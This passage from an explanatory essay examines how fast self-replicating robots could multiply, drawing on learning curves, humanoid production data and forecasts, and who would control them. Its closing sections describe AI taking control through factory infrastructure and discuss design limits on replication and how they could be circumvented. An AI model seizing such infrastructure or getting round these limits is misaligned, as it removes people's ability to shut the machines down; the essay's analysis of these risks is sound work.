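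The robots may work slowly, though. In the PhAIL test, people controlling a robot sorted about a quarter as many items as they did by hand. An AI might do better, since it wouldn't need hand controllers and a screen. But if the 5,000 hours assumed full human speed and robots reached only a quarter of it, a copy would take 20,000 hours and the number of robots would double every ten years. Binder says that AGIs will have plenty of patience, but this would not make the robots multiply faster.

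### Learning curves and consumption

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. From data on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before robots become twice as easy to make. The robot population's growth rate would then double. If that happened after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling took a year, the fourth would take six months and the seventh three months.

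Under that rule, doubling times shorten so quickly that the number of robots would become infinite in less than five years, so the trend can't last. Davidson and Hadshar calculate how fast robots would double by the time they used 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Their three cases give doubling times of a few days, a few hours and less than a second. The last result shows how unreliable the extrapolation is. Construction delays would stop the acceleration much earlier.

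The learning rate is also uncertain. Todd reports in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that solar costs fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, but that estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 per cent. Costs halve after about three doublings at 20 per cent but take more than 13 at 5 per cent, in which case the growth rate would barely change over the first few years.

People may also prefer to use robots for things other than building more robots. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. He expects governments and companies to reinvest more than that, because rivals that did would soon outgrow any that didn't. He thinks bans would slow the growth but are unlikely to prevent it, because if one country banned the robots, another could allow them and become much richer.

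This is the least certain part of his case, because it is a prediction about politics and his tables contain no evidence about politics. New mines, power lines and factories need land and permits, and people who live nearby can object. A government could also slow the growth without banning robots, for example by taking two years to approve each power station.

### Robots made and robots announced

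Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months since 2022. They warn that this trend started from tiny numbers and that most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robot arms, a much older product, was about 570,000 a year and took eight years to double. People and conventional machines did most of the work of building both kinds of robot, so neither trend measures self-reproduction.

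Announced capacity is much larger than shipments. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics' Oregon factory can make over 10,000 humanoids a year, but the company expected to ship only "hundreds" in 2025. Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, and Figure saw "a path to 100,000 robots" by 2029. UBTECH's sales are also far below the capacity of its Liuzhou factory.

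Forecasts go higher still, but they depend on robots becoming much more useful. If demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a forum version of Todd's estimates, suggests that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. That is at least 100 times as many as Denain and Rivière consider plausible. Their forecast is the better guide to the first few years because it accounts for reducers and the time needed to build factories.

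Their estimates leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after companies have deployed large numbers of capable robots. Their staffing figures suggest that this is because robot factories would need little labour. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, or 8 to 24 human hours per robot if each worker did 2,000 hours a year. Robots that took over all of this work would save only a small part of the 5,000 hours per robot assumed for the whole supply chain. To multiply quickly, they would also have to work for the suppliers and build new factories, mines and power stations.

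### Who would control the machines

Davidson and Hadshar warn that a country with a lead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. In Binder's example, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival if both economies doubled every year. The leading country could build weapons without defence workers and would need fewer soldiers, so a country with few people could become a major military power.

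The danger depends heavily on the doubling time. If economies doubled every ten years instead, a two-year lead would mean only about 15 per cent more production, and rivals would have time to respond. A leading country could also lose its advantage if it relied on a rival for magnets or chips. The country that leads in AI may not lead in manufacturing. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

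Automation could also concentrate power within a country. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A ruler who owned the robots would need neither, much as some rulers with oil wealth can already ignore their people. Binder doesn't consider this inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals. He thinks they could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation.

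The AI itself might also take control. Davidson and Hadshar note that many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity involve control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could bring that danger sooner. People might deliberately build the factories, let AI systems manage them, and then be unable to regain control, even if no machines escaped or multiplied by accident.

### Limits by design

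Engineers could limit the machines' growth by making them depend on imported parts. If each robot needs a chip that only outside suppliers can make, as Jensen's asteroid robots do, the suppliers can stop the growth by withholding chips, though existing robots would keep working until they wore out. But the owner has a strong incentive to remove the limit, since chip shortages slow production, and robots that can build any kind of factory could eventually build a chip plant.

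Another way to limit copying is to send the instructions from outside. A factory that received its instructions one step at a time from a distant computer would have no description of itself to pass on, unlike von Neumann's automaton, and it would stop copying itself if the signal stopped. The Autofac, with its remote AI, would work somewhat like this. Designers would have to prevent the machines from storing the instructions, which is difficult because 34 gigabytes was enough to describe NASA's whole lunar factory.

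Davidson and Hadshar also mention outside instructions, and machines that stop copying themselves under certain conditions and start making other things. They propose both as ways to get useful products from self-replicating machines, not as safety measures. Either could help prevent accidental growth, but neither would stop someone who controlled the machines from misusing them. Outside instructions could even make the concentration of power worse, because whoever sent the signal would control every factory that depended on it. If an AI sent the signal, people would need some other way to shut the factories down, such as control over their electricity or chip supply.
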